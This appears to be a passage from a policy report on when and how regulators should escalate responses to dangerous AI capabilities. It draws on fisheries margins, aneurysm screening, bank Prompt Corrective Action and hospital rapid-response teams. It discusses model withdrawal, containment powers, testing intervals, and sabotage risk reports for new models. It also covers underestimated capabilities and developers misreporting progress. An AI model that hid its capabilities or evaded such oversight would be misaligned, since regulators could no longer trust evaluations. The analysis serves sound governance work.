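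A regulator that sets a single capability threshold for every AI model assumes that the same score is equally dangerous in every setting. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, or that protects them badly, may need a lower threshold than one that keeps a similar model on secure servers.

### A margin for measurement error

Fisheries scientists have a standard way to allow for imprecise measurements. They estimate the smallest stock of fish that can safely replenish itself, which is the limit, and then set a precautionary level above it:

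precautionary level = limit × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the estimate's natural logarithm, so a σ of 0.2 means the estimate is typically off by about 20%. The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, on which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors below the middle. With σ at 0.2, the precautionary level is 39% above the limit, and a stock estimated to be exactly at that level has about a 5% chance of already being below the limit.

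A fish stock becomes dangerous when it falls, whereas an AI hazard becomes dangerous when it rises. The margin therefore has to go below the limit:

threshold = limit × exp(−1.645σ)

If the limit is 100, a σ of 0.2 gives a threshold of 72. A σ of 0.5 lowers it to 44, and a σ of 1 lowers it to 19.

This margin covers only measurement error. To allow for growth as well, the regulator divides the result as in the response-time formula:

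threshold = limit × exp(−1.645σ) / 2^(*t*/*d*)

In this version, *t* is the check interval plus the time it takes to act on a reading, and *d* is the doubling time. The table assumes a limit of 100, a signal that doubles every six months, and three months to act.

| Time between checks | Threshold if σ is 0.2 | Threshold if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45 | 28 |
| 3 months | 36 | 22 |
| 6 months | 25 | 16 |
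| 12 months | 13 | 8 |

Better tests and more frequent tests can partly replace each other. A regulator that checks every six months with a σ of 0.5 has to act at 16. It could wait until 28 if it checked monthly, or until 25 if it cut σ to 0.2.

The formula assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but some errors go consistently in one direction. According to Oliver-Williams and colleagues, English screeners measure the aorta between its inner walls, which gives a reading about 0.5 cm smaller than a CT scan would. That difference is more than a year's growth for a 5.0 cm aneurysm. The researchers argue that each measurement method should have its own threshold, which works because the difference is roughly constant.

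AI tests also often err in one direction, because weak elicitation makes scores too low. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) and disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

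The gap between a model's measured score and what a determined user could get out of it may differ from one model to the next, so the regulator has to estimate it for each one. If a determined user could get twice the measured score, the threshold for that model should be half as high.

### The cost of each mistake

The 5% in the fisheries formula is a convention. A regulator can work out a better figure by comparing how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do.

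Suppose a response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *B* if the harm were otherwise going to happen. If the probability of harm is *p*, waiting costs *p* × *B* on average. Responding costs *C* whether or not the danger was real. Responding is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / *B*

For example, delaying a model's release might cost $200 million and prevent a $20 billion disaster. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the delay would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 2%. If extra filters costing $10 million would prevent the whole loss, they are worth adding if the chance of disaster is above 0.05%.

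Surgeons make the same calculation when deciding whether to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA). *UK AAA screening programmes* puts the risk of death at 3.0% for planned open repair and 0.5% for endovascular repair, while a rupture kills about 82% of patients. Counting only deaths, open repair makes sense when the chance of rupture exceeds 3.0/82, or 3.7%, and endovascular repair makes sense when it exceeds 0.6%. Men with aneurysms just below the 5.5 cm threshold have a rupture risk of about 0.4% a year, so waiting another year is reasonable with either method.

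Over two years, however, the same calculation would favour endovascular repair. Trials of early endovascular repair found no such benefit, but the two in the pooled review had fewer than 1,100 patients in total, too few to detect a difference of a few deaths per thousand. Oliver-Williams and colleagues acknowledge the argument for a lower threshold where the operation is very safe, but see no evidence for changing the present one.

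*C* should include only what waiting would save. Most of the monitored patients in the ADAM trial eventually had the operation, so waiting often postponed its risks without removing them. Similarly, if a developer will need stronger security within a year anyway, waiting saves at most one year of its cost. That makes *C* smaller and justifies acting at a lower probability.

The rule also shows why the developer shouldn't choose the threshold. The developer bears most of the losses from a delay, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. A developer that counted only its own losses would wait for a much higher probability of disaster before acting than the public would want.

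The rule's weak point is that nobody can measure *B*, the loss from a disaster. If the disaster in the example might cost from $2 billion to $200 billion, the probability that justifies a delay ranges from 10% to 0.1%. No current test of an AI model can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. A regulator should therefore publish the loss it has assumed so that critics can challenge it. It may also want to act earlier than the rule suggests, because the rule uses average losses, which make a small chance of catastrophe count as no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size.

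### False alarms and slow detection

Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the regulator slower to notice real danger.

In this example, a regulator checks a signal every three months. When there is no danger, the readings vary by chance around a steady level, following a bell curve. A real danger raises that level by two standard deviations. The "5% line" in the table is the value that readings exceed 5% of the time when there is no danger.

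| Rule for raising the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in noticing real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above the 5% line | 5 years | 3 months |
| One reading above the 1% line | 25 years | 7 months |
| One reading above the 0.1% line | 250 years | 20 months |
| Two readings in a row above the 5% line | 105 years | 11 months |

The two-reading rule does better than a one-reading rule, which would take about 13 months to detect the danger if its threshold were set to produce a false alarm every 105 years. Two moderately high readings in a row are stronger evidence than either alone, and a rule that tests each reading separately doesn't use that extra evidence.

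Statisticians use cumulative sum charts to detect a long run of slightly high readings, even if no single reading stands out. After each check, they compare the reading with a reference value set slightly above its normal level. They add any excess to a running total and subtract any shortfall, but never let the total fall below zero. They raise the alarm when the total reaches a set threshold. Such a chart would probably have raised an alarm at the Davis-Besse reactor, where leakage settled at more than twice its old level but stayed within the limit.

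More frequent checks let the regulator detect danger sooner, but they also produce more false alarms unless the regulator raises the threshold. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, quarterly checks produce at least one false alarm in 19% of years without danger, and monthly checks in 46%.

The faster a hazard grows, the less delay a regulator can accept. A seven-month delay would hardly matter for most small aneurysms, but a signal that doubles every six months would more than double in that time. The delays in the table are for a hazard that stays the same size. A growing hazard becomes easier to detect, so the real delay would be somewhat shorter, but much of the safety margin is gone by the time the hazard is obvious.

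### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies mostly describe their thresholds in words, which makes this arithmetic hard to apply. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April the company specified the first meaning.

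Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power and on the time experiments take. A trigger based on productivity would therefore fire earlier than one based on the pace of progress. A regulator can't set a safety margin until it knows which of the two it is measuring.

An escalation trigger needs a threshold score as well as a named test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that xAI was the only developer whose framework specified the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities. Even xAI had not decided which scores would lead to which response.

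**Developers may be unable to "rule out" a crossing** even when the threshold is clear, because the evidence doesn't show which side of it a model is on. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it didn't have to decide first whether a model had crossed the threshold. This fits the rule that a less burdensome measure can be justified at a lower probability of danger, since a report takes relatively little work.

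"Cannot rule out" is too loose a standard for expensive responses. No test can exclude a capability completely, so a strict reading would require a response for every model, while a lenient one would let the developer decide how much doubt is acceptable. The regulator could instead require a response unless the developer shows that the probability that the model crosses the threshold is below a stated figure, such as 5%, derived from the cost rule. The estimates would still depend heavily on expert judgement, but asking several assessors for separate estimates before they discuss the model would at least show how far they disagree.

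**Early-warning thresholds** are a more practical form of safety margin. Google DeepMind's original framework, for instance, called for tests that would flag a model before it reached a critical capability level. Similarly, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff on a hypothetical US government AI project be required to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would require a pause.

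Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency. A model that passed its tests should therefore have stayed below the dangerous level even with six times as much effective compute. Anthropic also had to test again after a fourfold increase. If a model reached that fourfold increase before it was retested, a factor of 1.5 remained for error. By the fisheries formula, that is enough for a σ of about 0.25.

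In practice, nobody knew whether the error was that small. Anthropic disclosed in its review that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company relied on rough predictions and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The sixfold buffer was sensible, but it could protect against a surprise only if Anthropic could measure it.

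### When to test again

Developers have used two kinds of rule to decide when to repeat their tests. One requires new tests after a set increase in effective compute, and the other sets a maximum time between tests. Hastings-Woodhouse lists the compute increases used in three company frameworks: twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.

A compute rule adjusts automatically when development speeds up. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a twofold rule would require a test about every four months, a fourfold rule every seven, and a sixfold rule every nine. But a compute rule misses improvements that need no further training. A time limit makes sure somebody tests for those too.

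Anthropic's time limit between rounds of tests was originally three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The three-day delay made no practical difference, but doubling the interval could. Under the delay formula for prostate biopsies, if tests run every three months and each has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous capability, the average delay in finding it is 4.5 months. Tests every six months would need an 80% chance of catching it to keep the same average delay.

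Better preparation might achieve that, but a company that wants a longer interval should have to show how much its tests have improved.

These figures are precedents, not a guide to current company practice. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which assess all of its deployed models together. The May 2026 version refines how the company issues "off-cycle" updates on individual models. A company-wide report can reveal risks that separate tests miss, such as those from several models working together, but each new model still needs to be tested on time.

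A regulator could combine the two kinds of rule by requiring new tests when effective compute doubles or three months pass, whichever comes first. It could then shorten the interval as scores approach the threshold, as doctors do when an aneurysm grows. If the threshold is 25 and the signal doubles every six months, a model that scores 3 is about 18 months from the threshold, while one that scores 20 is less than two months from it. These estimates assume steady growth, but scores can jump between models, so every new model also needs its own test before anyone uses it, however low its predecessor scored.

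## Attaching a response and the power to carry it out

When a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the regulator must respond and needs standing power to do so. The response may be anything from a request for records to an order to withdraw the model. For American banks, a law known as Prompt Corrective Action has set both the responses and the power to impose them in advance since 1991. It sorts banks into five bands by their capital and lists what must happen in each.

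A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reach depositors, or the public fund that insures their deposits, only when the capital runs out. The stated purpose of *Prompt corrective action* in the U.S. Code is to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to that fund.

Congress passed the law after the savings and loan crisis, in which regulators let failing savings banks stay open while their losses grew. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, this neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and proposed a "tripwire" system that would require them to act.

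### The five bands

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many banks. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, sets out the bands and steps. The main ratio compares a bank's capital with its assets, counting risky assets more heavily, while the leverage ratio weights all assets equally.

| Band | Capital against risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What follows |
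|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital within 45 days; limits on growth and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Limits on executive pay, plus steps such as raising new capital or dismissing managers |
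| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, is 2% of assets or less | | Closure within 90 days, unless regulators justify an alternative |

Two further ratios also apply, and failing any one of them is enough to put a bank in a lower band.

Some steps take effect automatically. If a bank's quarterly accounts show that it is undercapitalised, the ban on dividends applies at once. In the next band down, regulators choose from a list, but the law presumes that they will take at least three of the steps unless FDIC finds that these would not help.

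Even the closure rule leaves room for judgement. Regulators can keep a critically undercapitalised bank open for longer than 90 days, but they have to document why, and the decision lapses after another 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised about a year after it entered that band, they must close it unless it is both solvent and improving and the heads of the agencies certify that it is viable.

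Regulators also have discretion to act sooner. After giving notice and a chance for a hearing, the FDIC can move a badly run bank down one band regardless of its capital, though not into the lowest.

### Why the steps came too late

The law faced no severe test in its first 15 years, until the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest bands between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and reasonably healthy.

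Another 25 banks failed without entering those bands. The fund's median loss on these banks was 29.1% of assets, compared with 27.7% for the banks that had gone through Prompt Corrective Action. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the rule appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance.

The main fault was using capital as the signal. Capital falls only when a bank recognises its losses, and by then its loans may have been going bad for a long time. In early 2007, overdue loans and similar problem assets made up 1.3% of assets at the banks that later failed, twice the share at healthy banks. A year later, the share was 4.5% at the banks that later failed and 1.3% at the healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, and nearly half of the banks that failed after entering the low capital bands had been in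 them for two quarters or less.

More than four in five of the failed banks that GAO reviewed had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. In many cases, regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or the mandatory steps began. The automatic response came late because it relied on capital, but regulators did little better when they had earlier signals and could use their own discretion. The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog likewise concluded that regulators had applied the rule properly but that its reliance on capital limited what it could do (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

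These figures leave out some of the rule's benefits. FDIC officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to avoid falling into the lower bands, and a bank that avoided trouble that way would not be among the 569. The officials also said the 90-day deadline gave them time to find buyers, which led to higher bids. State regulators, who often face pressure to keep a local bank open, could point to the deadline as a reason to close it.

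An earlier signal would allow earlier action, but with more false alarms. In GAO's model, a one-standard-deviation rise in problem loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. More than nine in ten banks with that warning sign would survive the year. The sign can justify an inspection or a limit on growth, but it is far too weak to justify closing the bank.

A graded response also has to let the regulator skip steps. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and 65% of the failed banks went past a rating of 3 within one quarter, for instance by dropping straight from 2 to 4. AI models can make similar jumps from one release to the next, so a regulator should not have to try every mild measure before using a strong one.

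### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank nearly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits came from venture-backed startups, and a large share was uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank invested much of the deposit money in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose.

Most of those losses did not yet count against its capital. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023. Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days later, had met the legal definition of "well capitalised". The two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

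As in the earlier crisis, supervisors had other evidence. In 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how Silicon Valley Bank planned for a sudden need for cash. The bank had about three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group. According to ABA Banking Journal, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco downgraded it in June 2022 and began enforcement action that August (July, according to GAO's 2024 report). The action was still unfinished when the bank failed.

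The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not done enough about the weaknesses they found. GAO attributes part of the delay to procedures that required examiners to consider how many concerns were open but didn't specify how many were too many. Federal Reserve officials replied that fixed criteria would leave examiners less room to deal with new kinds of risk. The agency still agreed to write clearer criteria, but GAO found in November 2024 that it had not yet done so.

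GAO also asked Congress to consider mandatory triggers based on signals other than capital, such as interest-rate risk and poor management. These would probably have prompted earlier action at both banks. But FDIC officials warned that the signals from past crises might not matter in the next one. A trigger for bad property loans, the obvious lesson of 2008, would not have addressed the problem that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

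Two of the three main federal bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), have since moved the other way. Since 2 November 2026, their rule has focused examiners' formal warnings on practices that could do material financial harm. In Federal Register (2026), the agencies reject the argument that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial trouble, and cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on financial risks. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) that the Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

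In 2021, examiners mostly criticised the bank's stress tests and contingency plans, rather than the financial risks from its uninsured deposits and the falling value of its securities. Findings about testing and planning may now be harder to turn into a formal warning.

### When automatic rules make a panic worse

Automatic rules can also do harm in a crisis. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, all counted in full, and $8 million of capital, exactly the 8% minimum. If it loses $2 million, it has $6 million of capital against $98 million of assets, or 6.1%. Without new capital, it would have to sell nearly a quarter of its remaining assets, shrinking to $75 million, to get back to 8%.

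If many banks do this at once, their sales lower prices, causing further losses that push more banks below the line. An industry group made a similar objection to GAO, arguing that the rule stops banks from using their capital cushions when they most need them. Others told GAO that the threat of closure scares off investors who might rescue a bank. GAO did not measure either effect, so it is unclear how much damage the rule did in 2008.

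An automatic order could come at a bad moment. If security teams rely on a model, withdrawing it during a wave of cyberattacks would weaken their defenses. An order that stopped one developer might also let a less careful rival take the lead. If the rule allows exceptions, an official can foresee such effects and adjust the order, for example by letting security teams keep their access.

### Where to use rules and where to use judgement

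GAO's 2024 report cites the Bank for International Settlements, which recommends using rules as a minimum standard and discretion for risks the rules didn't foresee. Whether a response should be automatic also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A trigger can automatically require an extra test, but someone should weigh the circumstances before withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

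Between these extremes, the regulator can set a default response that takes effect unless an official explains in writing why it should not. Any exemption expires after a set time. Inaction then requires a deliberate decision by a named official. The EU's rules on qualified alerts set a deadline for a decision, but they don't make action by the AI Office the default.

In August 2023, the FDIC attached a mild response to serious concerns that remain unresolved at the end of an examination cycle. The examiner must consider enforcement action and justify in writing any recommendation against it. Signature Bank had left some of the FDIC's recommendations open since 2018, so this rule would have required examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019. The outcome might have been the same, because examiners could still have decided against escalating.

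### The American intervention of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against an AI company. An executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

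This was an impressive demonstration of standing power, since the department needed no new statute and Anthropic complied. As long as a model runs on its developer's servers, a government with authority over the developer can have the model withdrawn.

But the government had not published a trigger before it issued the order. Other developers could not tell what capability or conduct to avoid, and outsiders had no standard for judging whether acting on 12 June was too early, too late or unjustified. The government also had not said what would have to change before the models could return. It may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as a weakness that attackers could have exploited. That would justify withholding the evidence for a time, but not the general conditions for using the power. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary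 framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### Proposed ladders for AI

The most detailed proposal comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which adapts Basel III, the international banking standards drawn up after the 2008 crisis. Under Basel III, banks with riskier assets need more capital. Under Mehta's scheme, developers would need stronger controls on riskier AI systems that they use internally, such as isolation from networks, limits on tools, slower deployment and more outside audits. Three measures would set the level of control:

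- **Effective compute-at-risk** multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Cumulative red-team hours** counts the time testers have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers and to deeper access.
- **The alignment robustness score** measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach has a compute-at-risk of 10²⁵. If the company connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, that figure quadruples without any further training. A threshold based on training compute alone would miss the change. The testing measure is adjusted in a similar way. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent testers count as 200 if they can see only the model's outputs, but count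 in full if they have access to its internal workings.

The scheme scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, their scores would stay the same even though the danger had probably grown. A regulator would therefore also need a fixed scale.

Mehta would also borrow the counter-cyclical buffer, which requires banks to hold more capital during a credit boom. The regulator would use an index of how fast the whole AI sector was advancing as a guide. It would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose what to do. Controls would tighten during a surge and relax during a plateau. They could also tighten at once if a model crossed a preset threshold for a dangerous capability.

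Developers might race to reach a milestone before stricter rules apply, or hide their progress. Mehta's remedies include gradual steps, audits and penalties for misreporting. Banks have gamed Basel's measures by choosing assumptions that make their assets look safer. Regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own calculation can fall below the standard one, and Mehta proposes a similar floor for AI.

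The comparison with banking has limits. As Mehta acknowledges, a model's capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check, and no market continuously prices an AI company's risk. Once a dangerous system has spread, nobody can step in the way a central bank does when it lends to a bank in a panic. The measures are also untested, so precise-looking scores could give false assurance.

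Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method does not specify triggers, so it is not an escalation ladder, but it helps to identify steps that a government could not carry out. Their pilot rated 13 powers, and a government would have had to prepare 12 of them before a crisis. The powers needed only in the worst scenarios were all forms of containment, covering computing facilities, models, deployment and infrastructure. The ratings are rough, but they suggest that a law could list "shut down the model" as its final step even if no agency were able to do it.

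Responses also depend on other organisations. A regulator may plan to cut off a model's computing power while the cloud provider plans to wait for a court order. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file their planned responses to specified scenarios. Each organisation would state its triggers, its planned actions and the resources it had committed. Filers might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Without such a penalty, companies could file impressive plans that they never expected to carry out.

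Anthropic has proposed tiers of economic policy tied to unemployment. Government statisticians already measure unemployment, and AI companies would find it hard to manipulate. But it is a lagging signal, and an ordinary recession could also trigger a tier. These faults matter less here than in controlling dangerous models, because a government can still support people after they lose their jobs, and they need the money whatever the cause.

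### Having the means to slow down

Some proposals ask for the ability to slow AI development without saying when to use it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for these tools to exist before anyone needs them.

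The threshold formula supports giving governments tools to act quickly, since a government that has them can wait for stronger evidence. People who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary may still worry that a government with such tools will be tempted to use them too early. That worry is a reason to publish the conditions for using them.

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to agree immediately on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they call for a framework that the companies negotiate jointly and third parties can verify. They present it as an addition to government action, which they expect to be slower than the technology.

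The statement contains no tiers or thresholds, so the companies would have to set them. They know the technology best, but each would benefit from terms that slowed its rivals more than itself. Outside verification would show whether they kept to the agreement, but not whether its thresholds were low enough. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed giving the government power to block risky training and adding a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

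### A possible ladder and who would decide

A ladder for frontier AI could combine automatic steps, expiring exemptions and discretion:

| Finding | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test reaches an early-warning threshold | Full test records to the regulator; more frequent tests | Automatic | After two rounds of tests below the threshold |
| A test reaches the main threshold | Named safeguards before release or wider internal use | Automatic, unless the regulator grants a written exemption of up to 90 days | When the developer shows they are no longer needed |
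| Safeguards fail a test or miss a deadline | Limits on who may use the model and for what | Regulator | When the safeguards pass an outside test |
| Serious harm is likely and milder steps would not prevent it | Withdrawal of the model or a halt to training | Regulator, with a second agency's agreement | After 30 days, unless both agencies renew it |

The 30-day and 90-day limits are only illustrations. In an emergency, the regulator should be able to go straight to the last row and seek the second agency's agreement within a few days.

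Bank regulation suggests how to choose that second agency. A supervisor that wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open needs the FDIC's agreement, and the FDIC's fund pays if the delay makes the losses worse. No agency insures the public against AI disasters, but the one responsible for cyber defence or public health would have to deal with the consequences, so it would have less reason to put off a difficult decision than an industry ministry would.

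Elected politicians should set the escalation ladder, because it involves choosing how much risk the public accepts, but they are less suited to deciding each case. A minister who fears losing access to American models, as some in Britain do, has a reason to delay that is unrelated to the test result.

The regulator also needs legal authority for every step. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive AI incident reports, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could assess them. Neither has a mandate to require these reports or enforce action on them.

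### Lifting a measure

Leaving a band should be harder than entering it, because otherwise a bank near the line would move in and out repeatedly. A company that controls an undercapitalised bank must guarantee the bank's recovery plan until capital has been adequate, on average, for four quarters in a row. A bank can ask the FDIC to change or withdraw an order when circumstances change, but the order stays in force while the FDIC considers the request.

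AI restrictions need a different test for when to lift them, because a model doesn't usually become less capable with time. If the regulator waited for the model's score to fall, the restriction might never end. The regulator could instead lift it when the developer's safeguards have improved, when defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit, or when better tests show that the first result was wrong.

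Automatic expiry prevents a forgotten order from lasting for years, but a hazard can outlast the order. If the regulator is short of staff or under pressure, a dangerous model could return because nobody renewed the restriction in time. For the most serious cases, the law could require the regulator to decide publicly, before the order ends, whether to renew it or let it lapse.

### Appeals

The FDIC normally gives a bank at least 14 days to respond before it issues an order. If the FDIC can't wait, it can issue the order without notice. The bank then has 14 days to appeal, and the FDIC has 60 days to consider the appeal, during which the order usually stays in force.

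An AI regulator needs the same power to act first. If an appeal suspended the order, a developer could publish a model's weights before the hearing, and no ruling could reverse that. But 60 days is too long for a company whose main product is off the market. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, so an appeal at the FDIC's pace could have ended about six weeks too late to help. A developer should get a first review within days from technically competent people who did not make the original decision, and should then be able to go to court.

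A wrongful order mainly harms the developer and its customers. A government could compensate them when a review finds that it had no reasonable basis to act, which would discourage careless orders. But if it had to pay whenever a danger turned out to be smaller than it looked, officials would hesitate in the uncertain cases the power is meant for.

### Political misuse

A government can use a regulator's power to withdraw a company's best product to punish that company for political reasons. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports for surveillance, demand hidden access to models or retaliate against developers the government dislikes. Making the system voluntary offers no protection, because a later government could make it compulsory and inherit all its data.

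Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, an oversight board with members from industry and civil society, judicial review, and sunset clauses that end the powers unless the legislature renews them. A published trigger also helps because a court can check whether its condition was met. A court reviewing the June order would have had no threshold to compare with the facts.

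Sunset clauses give companies that failed to stop a law another chance at every renewal, when the law lapses if the legislature does nothing. Mehta doesn't resolve this problem. Political pressure can also weaken a regime while it remains in force. The US council that identifies systemically important financial firms tightened its framework in 2023, and in 2026 proposed reversing part of the change. A legislature could reduce the risk by applying the sunset clause only to the power to withdraw models and making reporting and testing duties permanent.

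### Acting across borders

Under Basel III, a committee sets common banking standards, national supervisors apply them, and countries recognise one another's supervision. Mehta proposes the same arrangement for AI, with a shared format for reports. Mehta argues that agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would be enough to deter many companies from moving to escape the rules.

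Recognising another country's test results is easier than recognising its orders. A country that hosts a developer can stop training, secure the weights or withdraw a model everywhere. Other countries can usually only block access at home, and determined users may get round the block. They therefore rely on the host government to take the strongest measures, and it may weigh the risks differently.

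Foreign hospitals and companies also depend on American models, and when Washington restricts one, they may lose a service without warning or any right of appeal. Regulators could agree in advance to notify one another on the day they restrict a model, share as much of the evidence as they safely can, and give foreign users a way to ask for an exemption.

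## Making sure a trigger that fires is acted on

The people responsible can see a reading cross its threshold and still not act, as when American bank supervisors before 1991 let struggling banks keep operating. Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from hospitals. They routinely record patients' vital signs, so researchers can search past charts for patients who should have had help but did not get it.

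### Hospital teams that nobody calls

Patients on ordinary wards often show warning signs before their hearts stop. Many hospitals therefore have a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, whose critical-care staff come to the bedside when a patient's vital signs cross set values. A large Australian trial called MERIT tested these teams. Its criteria for calling the team included a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 breaths a minute, a pulse below 40 or above 140, and systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried for any other reason.

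*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. After four months of preparation, the hospitals with teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with a team and 5.86 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

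Hospital staff often did not act on the trigger. They called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

The trial may have found no benefit mainly for other reasons. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, notes that fewer than half of the patients who urgently needed intensive care in MERIT had met the criteria, and that about 90% of those who did meet them reached intensive-care doctors in both groups of hospitals. If so, ward staff were mostly getting help by other routes, and the new criteria added little. Arrests and unexpected deaths also fell in both groups during the study, which made any difference between them harder to detect.

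More preparation may lead to more calls. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff. Staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, more than five times the rate in MERIT, and long-term mortality fell. But the study covered only major surgery patients at a single hospital, so more of them probably needed the team than in MERIT.

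### Where the response breaks down

Doctors call the failure to summon a team on time "afferent limb failure", after the nerves that carry signals to the brain. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* explains that it can happen when staff do not detect an abnormal reading, do not record it, or record it but do not act.

*Delayed Medical Emergency Team Calls and Associated Outcomes* (Boniatti, Azzolini and colleagues, 2013) found late calls for 246 of 1,148 patients in Brazil, or 21.4%. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found a similar failure in 22.1% of the calls it examined at a Portuguese hospital. These figures look much better than MERIT's, but they include only patients for whom somebody eventually called, and so leave out any patient whom everyone overlooked. A regulator that wants to know how well its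 triggers work should therefore start from every reading above the threshold and count how many led to a response.

Calling for help does not guarantee that anyone comes. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* reports 95 calls over seven months at a Nigerian teaching hospital. Nobody responded to 11 of them, and the four team members never all arrived together. Those who missed calls said they were busy with other patients or duties. A trigger that depends on several fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If detection, recording, calling and arrival each work nine times in ten, independently, a patient gets help only 66% of the time.

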